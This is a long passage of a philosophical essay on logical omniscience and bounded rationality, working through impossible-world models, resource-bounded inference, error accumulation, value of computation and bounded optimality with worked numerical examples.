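| true | true | L9 and "if L9, then L12" give L12 |

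The general proof uses only "not" and "if", since these can define the other connectives. Suppose a complete world never contains both a sentence and its negation, and contains "if A, then B" exactly when it lacks A or contains B. Then we can describe an ordinary possible world by making every basic sentence in the complete world true and every other basic sentence false. Induction on sentence length shows that every sentence in the complete world is true in this possible world, so the complete world is consistent.

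An inconsistent complete world must therefore break one of the two conditions. If it contains both A and not-A, it already contains a contradiction. If it contains A and "if A, then B" but also not-B, one use of *modus ponens* gives a contradiction. Otherwise, it contains "not (if A, then B)" along with either not-A or B. Bjerring allows agents to infer both A and not-B from the negated conditional in one step, which again gives a contradiction. He notes that other standard sets of rules might need only a few more steps.

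With complete worlds, then, both possible models are unsuitable. If we leave out the blatantly impossible worlds, no impossible worlds remain and Ines is omniscient. If we include them, an agent may fail to rule out a world where it is both raining and not raining.

Bjerring leaves open the use of partial worlds, which don't settle every sentence. One such world might contain Ines's four beliefs and not-L12, but not L6, L9, or their negations. Finding a contradiction there takes more than one step. But if this world is open to Ines, she doesn't believe L6, which is only one step away from her beliefs. We could add L6 to the world to avoid this. Then L9 is one step away, and once we add L9, so is L12. The chaining argument therefore applies to partial worlds as well as to beliefs.

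### Models that allow any gap

A simpler response is to accept worlds with any mixture of truths and falsehoods. Ines can then miss L12, but she can also believe "A and B" without believing A. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern reached a similar result in a different way in their 1988 paper *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*. They kept the possible-worlds model for implicit beliefs, which include all their logical consequences, and added a list of sentences that the agent is aware of. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if it implicitly believes it and the sentence is on the list.

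Ines implicitly believes L6, L9 and L12. If the list contains everything except L12, she explicitly believes L9 but not the conclusion, L12. The list could also include L12 but leave out L6 and L9, in which case she would explicitly believe the conclusion but not the steps leading to it. Jago explains in *Belief and Bounded Rationality* that Fagin and Halpern wanted to allow this. They pointed out that a program might establish "A and B" within a time limit but not "B and A".

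"Aware" can't have its everyday meaning here, because Ines is thinking about L12 when she chooses who starts and would therefore count as believing it. Fagin and Halpern suggest, as one option, that the list contains whatever the agent could determine within a given time or amount of memory. Jago objects that we could then use this criterion to define belief directly, without first describing a perfect reasoner and then restricting what it believes. He uses logical consequence to describe what an agent is committed to instead. Ines is committed to L12 because, if she denied it, someone could show her that it follows, and we would expect her to give up either the denial or one of her four beliefs.

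Awareness models can describe an agent with any gap in its beliefs, which makes them useful for recording what someone believes but not for judging it. To say that Ines should have noticed L6, we need a reason to put L6 on her list, and the model doesn't supply one.

### What an agent can infer from here

Bjerring and Skipper require a competent agent to be able to infer the easy consequences of its beliefs, but not to believe them already. Their proposed test is whether the agent can immediately answer "yes" when asked if an easy consequence is true. An agent can pass without already holding the belief, because the question may prompt the inference.

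Their model allows any mixture of truths in impossible worlds, so nothing follows automatically from what an agent believes. They then add a way to say that the agent believes a claim after some chain of up to *n* steps, using rules that the modeller chooses. Ines believes L6 after one step, L9 after two and L12 after three. Steps add up, so if an agent needs one step to believe A and two to believe "if A, then B", it can believe B after 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.

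This avoids the collapse, because the induction assumed that the agent already held each new belief. If Ines can take only one step before answering, she can say "yes" to L6 but can't yet answer about L12. However, someone who asked her about L6, L9 and L12 in that order would get three correct answers, since each answer becomes a belief she can use for the next. This seems realistic, since good teachers often lead a student in this way through a proof the student could not have found alone.

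Under Bjerring and Skipper's model, Ines may miss any consequence that takes more than *n* steps to infer. They deliberately leave *n* and the rules open, so the model describes what an agent with a given ability could infer. Anyone who wants to judge Ines must still decide what ability to expect of her. Solaki objects in *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners* (2021) that the choice of *n* is arbitrary without empirical evidence. It is unclear why a conclusion that takes *n* steps should be within reach when one that takes *n* + 1 is not.

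Solaki instead gives each use of a rule a cost and subtracts it from the agent's remaining capacity. In her main example, the agent starts with 5 units of time and 4 of memory. *Modus ponens* costs 1 unit of time and 2 of memory. *Modus tollens*, which infers "not A" from "if A, then B" and "not B", costs 3 and 2. With the same figures, Ines would do as follows:

| Conclusion reached | Time left | Memory left |
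|---|---|---|
| none yet | 5 | 4 |
| L6 | 4 | 2 |
| L9 | 3 | 0 |

She can't reach L12, because another step would take 2 units of memory and she has none left. The type of rule matters as well as the number of steps. Even two uses of *modus tollens* would take 6 units of time, which is more than she has.

Solaki chose these figures as an illustration and leaves the real ones to psychology. There is good evidence that people find some rules harder than others, but psychologists disagree about why. Some think difficulty depends on the number of steps in a mental proof, and others on how many possible situations a person has to imagine. Subtracting memory in the same way as time also seems questionable, because a total that only goes down models fatigue better than storage. Ines can't get back time she has used, but if she writes down L9, she no longer needs to keep the earlier steps in mind.

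Solaki intends her models to provide norms as well as descriptions, because they set standards that bounded agents can meet. If her model is used as a norm with the figures above, Ines would be at fault for missing L9, which she has the resources to infer and a reason to want, but not for missing L12. An agent can also be excused for missing a conclusion because she lacks the necessary rule, even if applying it once would take few resources.

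How much computation a task takes also depends on the agent's strategy. *The problem of logical omniscience* (Estrup, 2025) outlines a framework that models how much computation an agent's inferences take as it carries out a task with a chosen strategy. Ines's strategy is to work up from three counters. If she knew that the lost positions are exactly the multiples of 3, she could divide twelve by three and finish in one step.

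### Measures that make long chains easy

Hintikka proposed measuring difficulty by how deeply a sentence nests words like "every" and "some", rather than by counting steps in a derivation like Ines's. An agent with competence *d* would recognise every logical truth up to depth *d* but might be wrong about deeper ones. Jago points out that this leaves agents omniscient about sentences without such words. If we treat L3, L6, L9 and L12 as basic sentences, Ines can't miss L12 however low her competence is. Jago also doubts that one number could describe a person's ability in every field, since a mathematician who has spent months on a theorem can follow far more complicated reasoning about it than about other subjects.

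*Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) measures an agent's effort by how many layers of cases it reasons through. At level 0, the agent can use a definite fact to simplify its other beliefs, then use the result to simplify them further. At level 1, it can also suppose that a basic claim is true, then that it is false, and accept whatever follows in both cases. Each further level allows one more layer of cases.

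Ines's derivation needs only level 0. L3 is a definite fact, and combining it with "if L3, then L6" makes L6 a definite fact, which she can use in the next step. A chain of a thousand conditionals would also be at level 0. Suppose instead that she believes "Tom or Una won" and "if Tom or Una won, the game is over". Concluding that the game is over takes one use of *modus ponens*, but here it is at level 1 because she has to consider the case where Tom won and the case where he didn't.

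This order of difficulty seems wrong for people but reasonable for a computer, which can chain together many thousands of definite facts quickly. It also shows another way to avoid the collapse. The induction requires a complete set of rules, but the rules an agent can apply without effort at level 0 are incomplete, so it can apply them without limit and still miss other consequences. Klassen and colleagues had to choose these rules with care, because they found that simply requiring an agent's separate pieces of information to combine under "and" would make it believe everything that followed from all of them together in their three-valued logic. Their levels describe what an agent would believe after a given amount of effort. Klassen and colleagues leave it to whatever controls the agent to decide how much effort it should make.

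In 2006, Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets proposed a test, based on proof size, for theories of knowledge rather than for agents. A theory passes if, whenever a statement of the form "F is known" is valid in it, F has a proof whose size is at most one fixed polynomial in the length of that statement. The usual possible-worlds theories count every logical truth as known. They fail the test if widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, because some logical truths would then have no proofs that short.

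A theory can pass if its statements about knowledge include the agent's justification. Let *e* be Ines's reason for L3, let *a*, *b* and *c* be her reasons for the three conditionals, and let a dot stand for one use of *modus ponens*. Her reason for L6 is then *a*·*e*, her reason for L9 is *b*·(*a*·*e*), and her reason for L12 is *c*·(*b*·(*a*·*e*)). After a thousand steps, her reason would contain a thousand dots, so the statement grows with the proof.

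But in such theories Ines has the combined reason for L12 as soon as she has the four separate ones, even while she is offering to go first. A theory can therefore pass the test without being able to represent her mistake, and passing gives us no standard for judging her. Like complexity classes, the test concerns how fast something grows, so a justification with a billion steps would be acceptable if it were written out in full in the statement.

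### A boundary that nobody can locate

Reading the induction backwards, we can conclude that every agent that misses a consequence with a proof must miss an easy one somewhere. Ines believes the four premises but not L12, so some line of the derivation must be the first one she doesn't believe. That line is one step away from things she does believe.

Jago accepts this in a 2013 article and a 2014 book, which Bjerring and Skipper discuss. He calls missing an easy consequence an epistemic oversight, and thinks that attributing a particular oversight to an agent would mean treating the agent as irrational. His solution is that it is never determinate which easy consequence the agent has missed. He compares this to a series of colour samples that changes gradually from red to orange, where nobody can point to the last red one. Likewise, Ines's beliefs stop somewhere between L3 and L12, but we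 could never rightly assert that she has missed L6 in particular.

Bjerring and Skipper reply with the example of a simple artificial agent. In a version adapted to the counters, the agent believes exactly Ines's four premises and can use *modus ponens* only once. The only easy consequence of its beliefs is L6. Since it must have missed an easy consequence, it has determinately missed L6. They also argue that vagueness can't explain why an agent that lacks a belief can still answer "yes" immediately when asked. On their own account, the agent infers the answer on the spot.

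The artificial agent is a convincing counterexample to Jago's view if its beliefs are entries in a list that anyone can read. His view is more plausible for people. Before anyone asks Ines about six counters, it may really be unclear whether she already believes L6 or is merely ready to infer it. But if so, his view describes how we attribute beliefs and gives us little help in judging them, because under it we can say that Ines has missed an easy consequence but can never say which one.

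### When errors add up

An agent that does reach the end of a long derivation may still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. Suppose the game starts with 3,003 counters, and Ines works her way up from L3 three counters at a time, which takes 1,000 steps. If she gets each step right with a probability of 99.9 per cent, and her errors are independent, the chance that she makes none is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

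If a reasoner has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of getting each step right, her chance of completing a three-step derivation without a mistake is about 99.7 per cent. After 693 steps, she is more likely than not to have made a mistake. To have a 95 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without one, she would need to be right about 99.995 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to AI models that write out long puzzle solutions.

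The 37 per cent figure is the chance that every step is right. The chance that the conclusion is true is higher, because a derivation containing a mistake can still reach a true conclusion. If half of the derivations with mistakes did so, the conclusion would be true in about 68 per cent of cases.

The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose Ines makes no errors on nine days out of ten but gets 1 per cent of steps wrong on the tenth, when she is tired. Her average error rate is still 0.1 per cent, but on a day chosen at random she has about a 90 per cent chance of completing all 1,000 steps without a mistake, because her errors are concentrated on the bad days. Similarly, a bug may make a program repeat the same error, while a correct program on reliable hardware may make none.

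In *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, Schechter uses the accumulation of error to argue that a belief can be unjustified even when someone has competently deduced it from a single justified belief. Philosophers already knew that this can happen with many premises, because small risks that each one is false can add up to a large risk, as with the author who expects a mistake somewhere in her careful book.

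We can combine Ines's beliefs into a single premise, "L3, and adding three counters to a lost position always gives a lost position". From this she deduces the same sentence with L6 in place of L3, then with L9, and so on for 1,000 steps. A coherent agent's credence can't fall at any step, because each sentence entails the next. But Schechter thinks that someone who has made such a long series of deductions should suspect a mistake. Ines should therefore not believe the conclusion, although she is still justified in believing the premise.

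If every competent deductive step preserved justification, a chain of such steps from justified beliefs would always end in a justified belief, however long the chain. Schechter concludes that no deductive inference is completely secure. He suspects that some principle connecting deduction with justified belief is correct, but thinks it must be rather complicated. On his view, to be rational, a fallible agent must sometimes not believe a remote consequence of its beliefs, even after deducing it correctly.

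Schechter considers a reply, which he traces to Timothy Williamson's work on knowledge, that the argument confuses having a justified belief with being justified in believing that it is justified. On this view, if Ines has made no mistake, her belief about 3,003 counters is justified, and her doubts only remove her justification for believing that it is. Smithies says something similar about the mathematician who may have been drugged.

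The reply may be right as an evaluation of the belief, but it gives Ines no usable advice. She can't tell a perfect derivation from one with a slip at step 612, so she has to respond to a large bet on the conclusion the same way in both cases. Doubting the result and looking for a check seems much more sensible than betting as if she were certain. Here she can easily check it by dividing 3,003 by 3.

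## Counting the cost of thinking

If Ines had no quick way to check her conclusion about 3,003 counters, she would have to spend an afternoon going through all 1,000 steps again. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how likely she is to have made a mistake, how much she has bet, and what else she could do with the time. Several theories build these considerations into the standard of rationality, so that missing a consequence counts as a defect in an agent only if the thinking needed to find it was worth doing.

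### From the best choice to a reasonable procedure

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian trace one version of this idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who distinguished two types of rationality in 1971. Type I is the rationality of standard decision theory, in which an agent maximises expected utility and deliberation has no cost. In type II, the agent maximises expected utility after subtracting the cost of deliberation. A chess player with type I rationality always makes the best move, while one with type II rationality stops searching when more search would cost more than it is likely to gain.

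In 1955, Herbert Simon called for replacing the perfect rationality of "economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms really have (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). Chess was one of his examples. No player can examine every continuation, so a sensible player looks at a few promising moves and picks one that seems good enough.

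Simon called this kind of search satisficing. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) gives the example of someone booking a hotel for a conference. She wants a room under $150, within five miles, with at least three stars and breakfast, and she takes the first one that meets all four conditions. This saves her a lot of time, but she may reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and then book a barely adequate one for $149.

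Good's agent still looks for an optimum, but it now takes the effort of thinking into account. Simon asked instead whether the agent's procedure was rational, and wrote in 1976 that behaviour is procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". Russell and Subramanian find his work useful for describing people and firms but think it gives no general account of what an agent should do. Simon could calculate the best aspiration level for some problems, but he didn't compare satisficing with other designs.

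### What a minute's search is worth

The value of computation is the expected improvement in a decision from further thinking, minus what the thinking costs. Suppose a chess player is choosing between two moves. She estimates that move A gives her a 0.55 chance of winning and move B a 0.50 chance. A minute's search would show her that B is really worth either 0.70, which she thinks has probability 0.2, or 0.45, which has probability 0.8. (These average 0.50, her present estimate for B.)

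If she doesn't search, she plays A and expects 0.55. If she does search, she plays B when it turns out to be worth 0.70 and A otherwise, so she expects

0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.58.

The search improves her expected result by 0.03. Spending a minute on it now leaves her less time for later moves, which lowers her expected result. If that loss is below 0.03, she should search. If it is 0.04, the value of computation is −0.01 and she should play A at once.

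Suppose using the minute would lose her 0.04, so she plays A without searching, and B was in fact worth 0.70. She gives up 0.15 that a logically omniscient player would have gained. On this view, her failure to find B is a limit, because she could expect the search to lose her more than it gained. If the minute would lose her only 0.01 and she still skips it, that is a defect, even if B was worth only 0.45 and she lost nothing by skipping the search.

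Thinking has no benefit if it can't change what the agent does. If the search could only show B to be worth 0.54 or 0.49, she would play A either way. The benefit is greater when the options are closer in value. If A were worth 0.50, the same as B, the same search would improve her expected result by 0.04 instead of 0.03.

Thinking that costs nothing never lowers the expected result, provided the agent's estimates are coherent. Whatever the player learns about B, she can still play A, so she can't expect less than 0.55. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the corresponding rule about information, sometimes called Good's principle, as a piece of Bayesian lore. According to this lore, any apparent exception involves a hidden cost of learning.

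### Choosing a program and paying for it

*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) presents a general model of decisions in which computation lowers the decision maker's utility. In the main example, someone without a computer is asked whether a given number is prime. A right answer earns $1,000 and a wrong one loses $1,000, but she can say "pass" and collect $1. Halpern and Pass expect many people to take the $1 unless the number is simple.

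That expectation needs a further assumption. Someone who cares only about her average winnings, and has credence *p* in her best guess, should answer if

1,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) > 1,

which holds whenever *p* is above 0.5005. So she should pass only if she is almost perfectly undecided. People who pass more often presumably mind losing $1,000 more than they would enjoy winning it.

In the model, the agent doesn't choose an answer directly. She chooses a Turing machine, which is a mathematical model of a program, and the machine produces the answer. The expected utility of a machine *M* is

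Σ Pr(*s*, *t*) · *u*(*s*, *t*, O(*M*, *s*, *t*), C(*M*, *s*, *t*)),

where the sum runs over all states *s* and inputs *t*. O is the output of the machine and C is its complexity, which may stand for running time, memory or something else. The utility *u* depends on both, so a correct answer can be worth less if it takes too long.

The formal version of the primality example uses numbers below 2^40. A correct answer is worth 10 points and a pass is worth 1, but a machine that runs for more than 2^20 steps (about a million) loses 10. A machine that always answers correctly but exceeds this limit therefore scores 10 − 10 = 0, which is worse than passing immediately. If the agent is sure that a machine is always right and gives probability 2/3 to its finishing in time, she expects to score 2/3 × 10 ≈ 6.67 by running it.

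Whether a number is prime and how long a program runs on a given input are both mathematical facts. To let an agent be uncertain about these facts, Halpern and Pass include impossible states, such as one in which a composite number counts as prime. These states serve the same purpose as the impossible worlds Bjerring examined, but each one also has a probability.

The model can put a price on help with a calculation. Suppose someone has time to try 2^20 combinations on a safe that contains a secret worth $1,000,000 and has a combination of 40 binary digits. Her chance of opening it is about one in a million, so the attempt is worth about $0.95. If she learns the first 20 digits, she can try every remaining combination and is certain to succeed. She should therefore be willing to pay almost the whole million for those digits, even though a standard calculation of the value of information seems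 to give them a value of zero, because they tell her nothing about the secret.

The value of a fast and perfect primality test depends on how the numbers are chosen. Only about 4 per cent of numbers below 2^40 are prime, so if a number is drawn at random from that range, an agent who always says "not prime" does nearly as well as one with the test. If primes and composites are equally likely, Halpern and Pass estimate that an agent without the test can't expect much more than the 1 she gets for declining to answer, so the test is worth close to 9.

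Another example involves a purely logical failure. An agent receives a payoff of 100 for correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100. An informant offers to reveal the number if the agent can factor the product of two large primes. The factors follow from arithmetic, so the offer raises a logically omniscient agent's expected payoff from 1 to 100. An agent that lacks the computing resources to find them gains almost nothing.

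Penalising computation can also overturn familiar results about choice. In ordinary decision theory, randomising never beats the best fixed choice. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) considers a penalty for late answers, where a randomised primality test might meet a deadline that every deterministic test would miss.

*Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) gives an example from rock-paper-scissors. Suppose that randomising reduces a player's payoff slightly compared with playing a fixed move. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move does at least as well on average as randomising even before that reduction, so neither player will randomise in equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them could do better by switching. The game therefore has no equilibrium, and the players can't both meet a standard that requires each to make the best reply to the other.

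### The best program for the machine

Russell and Subramanian object that Good's type II rationality is still too demanding. In chess, thinking means examining positions that might arise. An agent with type II rationality and a time limit for each move would examine whichever sequence of positions led it to the best move. But working out which positions to examine may take more computation than examining them. Russell and Subramanian also reject calculative rationality, which a program has if it eventually finds the right answer. A chess program with this property might take 10^50 times too long to choose a move, and would lose on time.

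They propose to judge programs instead. Let *M* be a machine, L*_M* the finite set of programs it can run, and **E** a set of environments with a probability for each. V(*l*, *M*, **E**) is the expected utility of running program *l* on *M* in those environments. A program is bounded-optimal if it does at least as well as any other in the set:

*l*_opt = argmax V(*l*, *M*, **E**), with *l* ranging over L*_M*.

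Since the set is finite, at least one program must satisfy the definition. Russell and Subramanian consider tournament chess against human grandmasters on a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. That is 2^26 bits, so the machine has 2^(2^26) possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Nobody knows which of them has the best expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could tell us how to make the best use of, say, ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem. So the definition gives a standard without a general method of meeting it. Producing a better program for the same machine is enough to show that a program falls short, but showing that a program is bounded-optimal is usually much harder.

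In simple cases, it is possible to work out the best program for a machine. Suppose the machine can run several procedures, each with a known running time and quality. If the deadline is fixed, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that will finish in time. If each second of running time reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, the best program runs the procedure with the highest quality after that reduction. The choice is more complicated when the deadline is uncertain. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds, and the machine then uses the best result it has.

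| Program | Expected quality |
|---|---|
| 2-second procedure only | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| 7-second procedure only | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| 5-second procedure only | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 2-second procedure, then 5-second procedure | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The procedure with the highest quality comes third, because it usually doesn't finish. The last two programs tie for best.

Russell and Subramanian apply the method to a simulated mail sorter, which has to read the address on each letter before the next letter arrives. Letters arrive at random intervals. The sorter uses 40 neural networks that take from 1 to 40 seconds, and a letter goes to a reject bin if the next one arrives before any network has finished. Slower networks are more accurate. A network that takes *t* seconds has a success rate of 1 − e^(−0.9*t*), which is 59 per cent for the 1-second network and 99 per cent for the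 5-second one.

They compare the best sequence of networks with the best single network, and also with networks chosen to finish in time for 50 or 90 per cent of letters. The best sequence and the best single network both perform best at about six letters a minute. At that rate the sequence does about 7 per cent better on the same hardware. Running a quick network before a slow one means the machine already has an answer if the slow one doesn't finish, so it rejects fewer letters. The sequence also performs much better when letters arrive at more irregular intervals.

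### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is sensitive to tiny details, since a program that wastes one instruction may fail the test. Russell and Subramanian therefore define an asymptotic version. Let V*(*l*, *M*, *n*, **E**) be the worst result of program *l* in any environment of complexity *n*. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are numbers *k* and *n*₀ such that, for every other program *l*′ and every *n* > *n*₀,

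V*(*l*, *kM*, *n*, **E**) ≥ V*(*l*′, *M*, *n*, **E**),

where *kM* is the same machine running *k* times as fast. In other words, the program would match any rival in hard enough environments if it had a machine faster by some fixed factor.

This tolerance allows a program to work without knowing the deadline. The program runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the best result. If it is interrupted after *t* seconds, where *t* is at least 1, the first deadline *d* in the series that is no shorter than *t* is less than 2*t*. The programs up to and including that one take at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + *d* seconds, which is less than 2*d* and therefore less than 4*t*. A machine four times as fast would have finished them all by time *t*, so its answer is at least as good as that of a program designed for a deadline of exactly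 *t* seconds and run at the original speed.

The asymptotic standard has the same weakness for chess as Aaronson's use of complexity classes, since a program that does well on enormous boards may play badly on the ordinary one. The factor *k* could also be huge. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically bounded-optimal program unless *k* were enormous, but they don't give a limit.

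### Judging the program and its designer

A bounded-optimal chess program will sometimes miss a forced mate that it would have found with one more second of search. Under this standard the miss isn't a defect, because no other program for that machine would have scored better overall. To fault the program, a critic would have to show that a better one was available. A single move, good or bad, isn't enough evidence to judge a program.

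The program didn't choose itself, so if the machine could have run a better one, the criticism applies to the design. In Russell and Subramanian's account, the utility function belongs to the problem that the designer has to solve, and the agent need not contain any representation of it. An engineer who installs a single network in the mail sorter gives up about 7 per cent of its performance. The sorter then does exactly what its program makes it do with every letter. (The division is less clear for an agent that rewrites its own program as it learns, a case that Russell and Subramanian leave open.)

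They compare their proposal to the move in ethics from judging individual acts to judging general policies. They also cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who considered how a philosophy department should choose its PhD students and concluded that the best procedure might be neither elegant nor illuminating. A rejected applicant may have been better than someone the department accepted, but that alone doesn't show that it should have used a different procedure.

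The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that it is rational to be irrational when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth. On Simon's indirect reading there is no paradox, and the traveller who books the $149 room acts rationally because she searched rationally. On the direct reading, which Thorstad prefers, she may search rationally and still book irrationally, because the effort of deliberating affects which search method has the highest expected utility but not which hotel does.

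He supports this with a harder case. A mother with little money gives her attention to food, school and keeping the lights on, takes out a loan she can't repay, and loses the family's home. Thorstad thinks she allocated her attention rationally. He also thinks her family can blame her for the loan, and concludes that taking it was irrational. The step from blame to irrationality is doubtful, since many people would not blame her at all if she couldn't have spared the attention. Even without that step, it is useful to separate whether she allocated her attention rationally from whether taking the loan was rational. People who learn that they booked the wrong hotel usually want to change the booking, even if they would search in the same way next time.

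Whether the player chose well between moves A and B depends on whose estimates we use. A had the higher expected utility by her own estimates, but B did by the estimates of someone who had completed the search. The time and effort the search would have taken can justify her decision not to do it, but they don't determine which estimates we should use to judge the move.

### Deciding how to decide

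The player already had the figures she needed to calculate the value of searching. Normally she would have to work them out, which also takes time. If working them out would take ten seconds, she has to decide whether it is worth ten seconds, and making that decision takes time too.

Thorstad describes the same regress for someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She can choose an amount right away, or first choose a way of thinking about it. There are also several ways to choose how to think, and so on without end. If each choice is rational only when the choice of how to make it is rational, it may seem that nobody can rationally do anything.

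Some economists have tried to solve the whole series at once. In a 1991 paper, Barton Lipman showed that such a series can converge to a single problem that includes all the levels. Thorstad replies that this problem looks nothing like one a bounded agent faces, because each new level is harder to think about and brings smaller benefits. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that the agent should stop deliberating at some level and accept a satisfactory option. Thorstad agrees that people should stop, but says a solution has to explain why stopping is rational. Satisficing can't explain this, because the agent may have to deliberate about what counts as satisfactory.

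His own answer is that these are separate problems, and an agent can solve one without solving the rest. Someone faces a problem only if she has options to choose from, so people probably face only the first few levels. At the twelfth level, the best thing to do may be nothing. She also doesn't have to calculate anything to respond well. People often decide whether to keep thinking based on a feeling that a question is easy or an answer is shaky.

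This removes the worry that no choice can be rational until an infinite series is complete, but it leaves open when the player should stop searching. She might follow a rule of thumb, such as thinking longer when two moves look equally good and the game depends on the choice. We can judge that rule by her results over many games without asking her to justify each use, which is how we judge a program under bounded optimality.

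Designers still have to decide how long to spend looking for a better program, but they can spread that time over many decisions. A mail sorter that handles six letters a minute day and night sorts more than three million a year. It would be absurd to spend a month thinking about one letter, but a month of design work spread over a year's mail adds less than a second per letter.

### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

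The player treated her search like a lottery, with a 0.2 chance of one outcome and a 0.8 chance of the other. But the search is a fixed calculation, so its result is already settled. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that this is a basic difficulty for theories of bounded rationality. Estimates made with limited computation can't be expected to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation too. For example, two equivalent statements should have the same credence, but an agent may need a long proof to discover that they are equivalent.

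The problem can lead an agent to waste time. Suppose the player still values B at 0.50 but gives probability 0.3, instead of 0.2, to finding that it is worth 0.70. Her estimates are now inconsistent, since 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.525, not 0.50. She expects 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.595 from searching, a gain of 0.045, so she is willing to search even if the time it takes lowers her expected result by 0.04. If B is worth 0.70 in only a fifth of such positions, the search gains her 0.03 on average, and using that much time leaves her 0.01 worse off.

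Critch and Krueger point out that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald admitted in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing* that they treated fixed computations as if they were random experiments. Russell and Wefald had no satisfactory axioms for agents with limited computing power, so they defended their formulas by pointing to practical results. Critch and Krueger complain that later theories, including Halpern and Pass's, still use ordinary probabilities for the results of unfinished computations.

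Halpern and Pass can represent an agent who is wrong about whether a number is prime. But they still assume that her probabilities over all the states, including the impossible ones, are coherent, so her uncertainty about arithmetic has to be perfectly consistent.

The objection is less serious for bounded optimality, which doesn't require a program to have credences. A chess program may use a crude rule for when to stop searching, and it is judged by how well it does against its opponents. A designer who wants to predict which program will do best still faces the difficulty, but she can often run the programs and compare the results. Another response allows estimates to be incoherent at any given moment and requires only that the agent learn to correct them in the long run.

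### Costs that can excuse anything

Halpern and Pass deliberately leave their measure of complexity open, which helps them explain several apparent biases. For example, people tend to give too much weight to the first evidence they hear. Halpern and Pass suggest that taking in each new piece of evidence takes a little effort, so at some point it is reasonable to stop listening.

Suppose someone has to guess whether a hidden digit is 0 or 1, with both equally likely. A correct guess earns 1 point. She can read any number of signals, each of which independently gives the right digit 80 per cent of the time, but she loses 0.03 points for each one she reads. She decides in advance how many to read, then guesses the digit that most of them give.

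| Signals read | Chance of a correct guess | Expected result after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.770 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.806 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.792 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.757 |

She should read three signals and ignore the rest, even if the next hundred would all contradict them. On this view, her failure to change her mind reflects a limit. Halpern and Pass explain polarisation in a similar way. Two people who hear the same evidence in the same order can reach opposite conclusions if one starts closer to certainty and stops listening sooner.

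Cognitive scientists call this general approach resource-rational analysis. They describe the problem a person faces and how much time and effort different ways of solving it take, work out which method is best, and compare it with what people do. If the two don't match, they revise the description and try again.

That last step is open to the objection that a suitable cost can excuse any failure. A cost of 0.06 per signal makes it optimal for the person to read only one, and a cost of 0.02 makes it optimal to read five. If we chose the cost after seeing her behaviour, we would find her rational in all three cases.

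A badly chosen comparison can also make every error inexcusable. Halpern and Pass note that if the agent chooses a machine after learning which number she has to test, one of the best machines just prints the right answer, like the one-word programs for single sentences of first-order logic. The agent may not know which machine to choose, but she can't blame a wrong answer on the computation that machine would need. Similarly, for any single chess position there is a tiny program that immediately plays the best move. If bounded optimality applied to that position alone, every departure from optimal play would be a defect. The standard is useful only when the same program has to deal with many positions.

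To avoid both problems, we have to specify the machine, the resources that thinking uses and the range of situations before we look at the failure. This is fairly easy for the mail sorter, and we can then use the standard to fault the single-network design. The hardware doesn't excuse that design, because the same hardware could run a better program. It is harder to say what a person's hardware is, and Thorstad tried to solve this problem by holding the person's cognitive architecture fixed.

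### Do agents think where it pays?

If we know the costs independently, we can test the theory's prediction that agents will think longer when further thought is more likely to improve the decision. Halpern and Pass discuss some indirect evidence from Harvard University, which offered its professors new health-care options. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found that older professors who already had a plan chose the new options much less often than new professors did. Someone with a satisfactory plan has less to gain from studying the alternatives, so keeping it may be reasonable.

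But the same behaviour could come from attachment to the familiar. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found that, in some cases, people were more likely to keep what they had when there were more alternatives. Halpern and Pass can account for this by assuming that starting the analysis costs more when the list is longer. That is plausible, but nobody measured the cost, so the finding doesn't test their theory.

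Thorstad considers a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. He cites evidence that people who make this mistake often have some sense that they might be wrong. He suggests that they may still be managing their thinking rationally, because checking every quick answer would take too much effort. Skipping the check is reasonable if nothing depends on the answer. If a large prize depended on it, skipping the check would be a defect even on a theory that accounts for the effort of thinking, because checking would take only a few seconds.

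Online chess allows a more direct test, because the clock records how long players think and a chess engine can estimate how much they stand to gain by thinking longer. *Time spent thinking in online chess reflects the value of computation* (Russek et al., 2022) analysed millions of games and found that players spent more time on positions where planning was more beneficial, and that stronger players did this more. The result supports the prediction about how people divide their time between positions, but it doesn't show that they spend the right amount in total, since a player could divide her time sensibly and still play every move too slowly.

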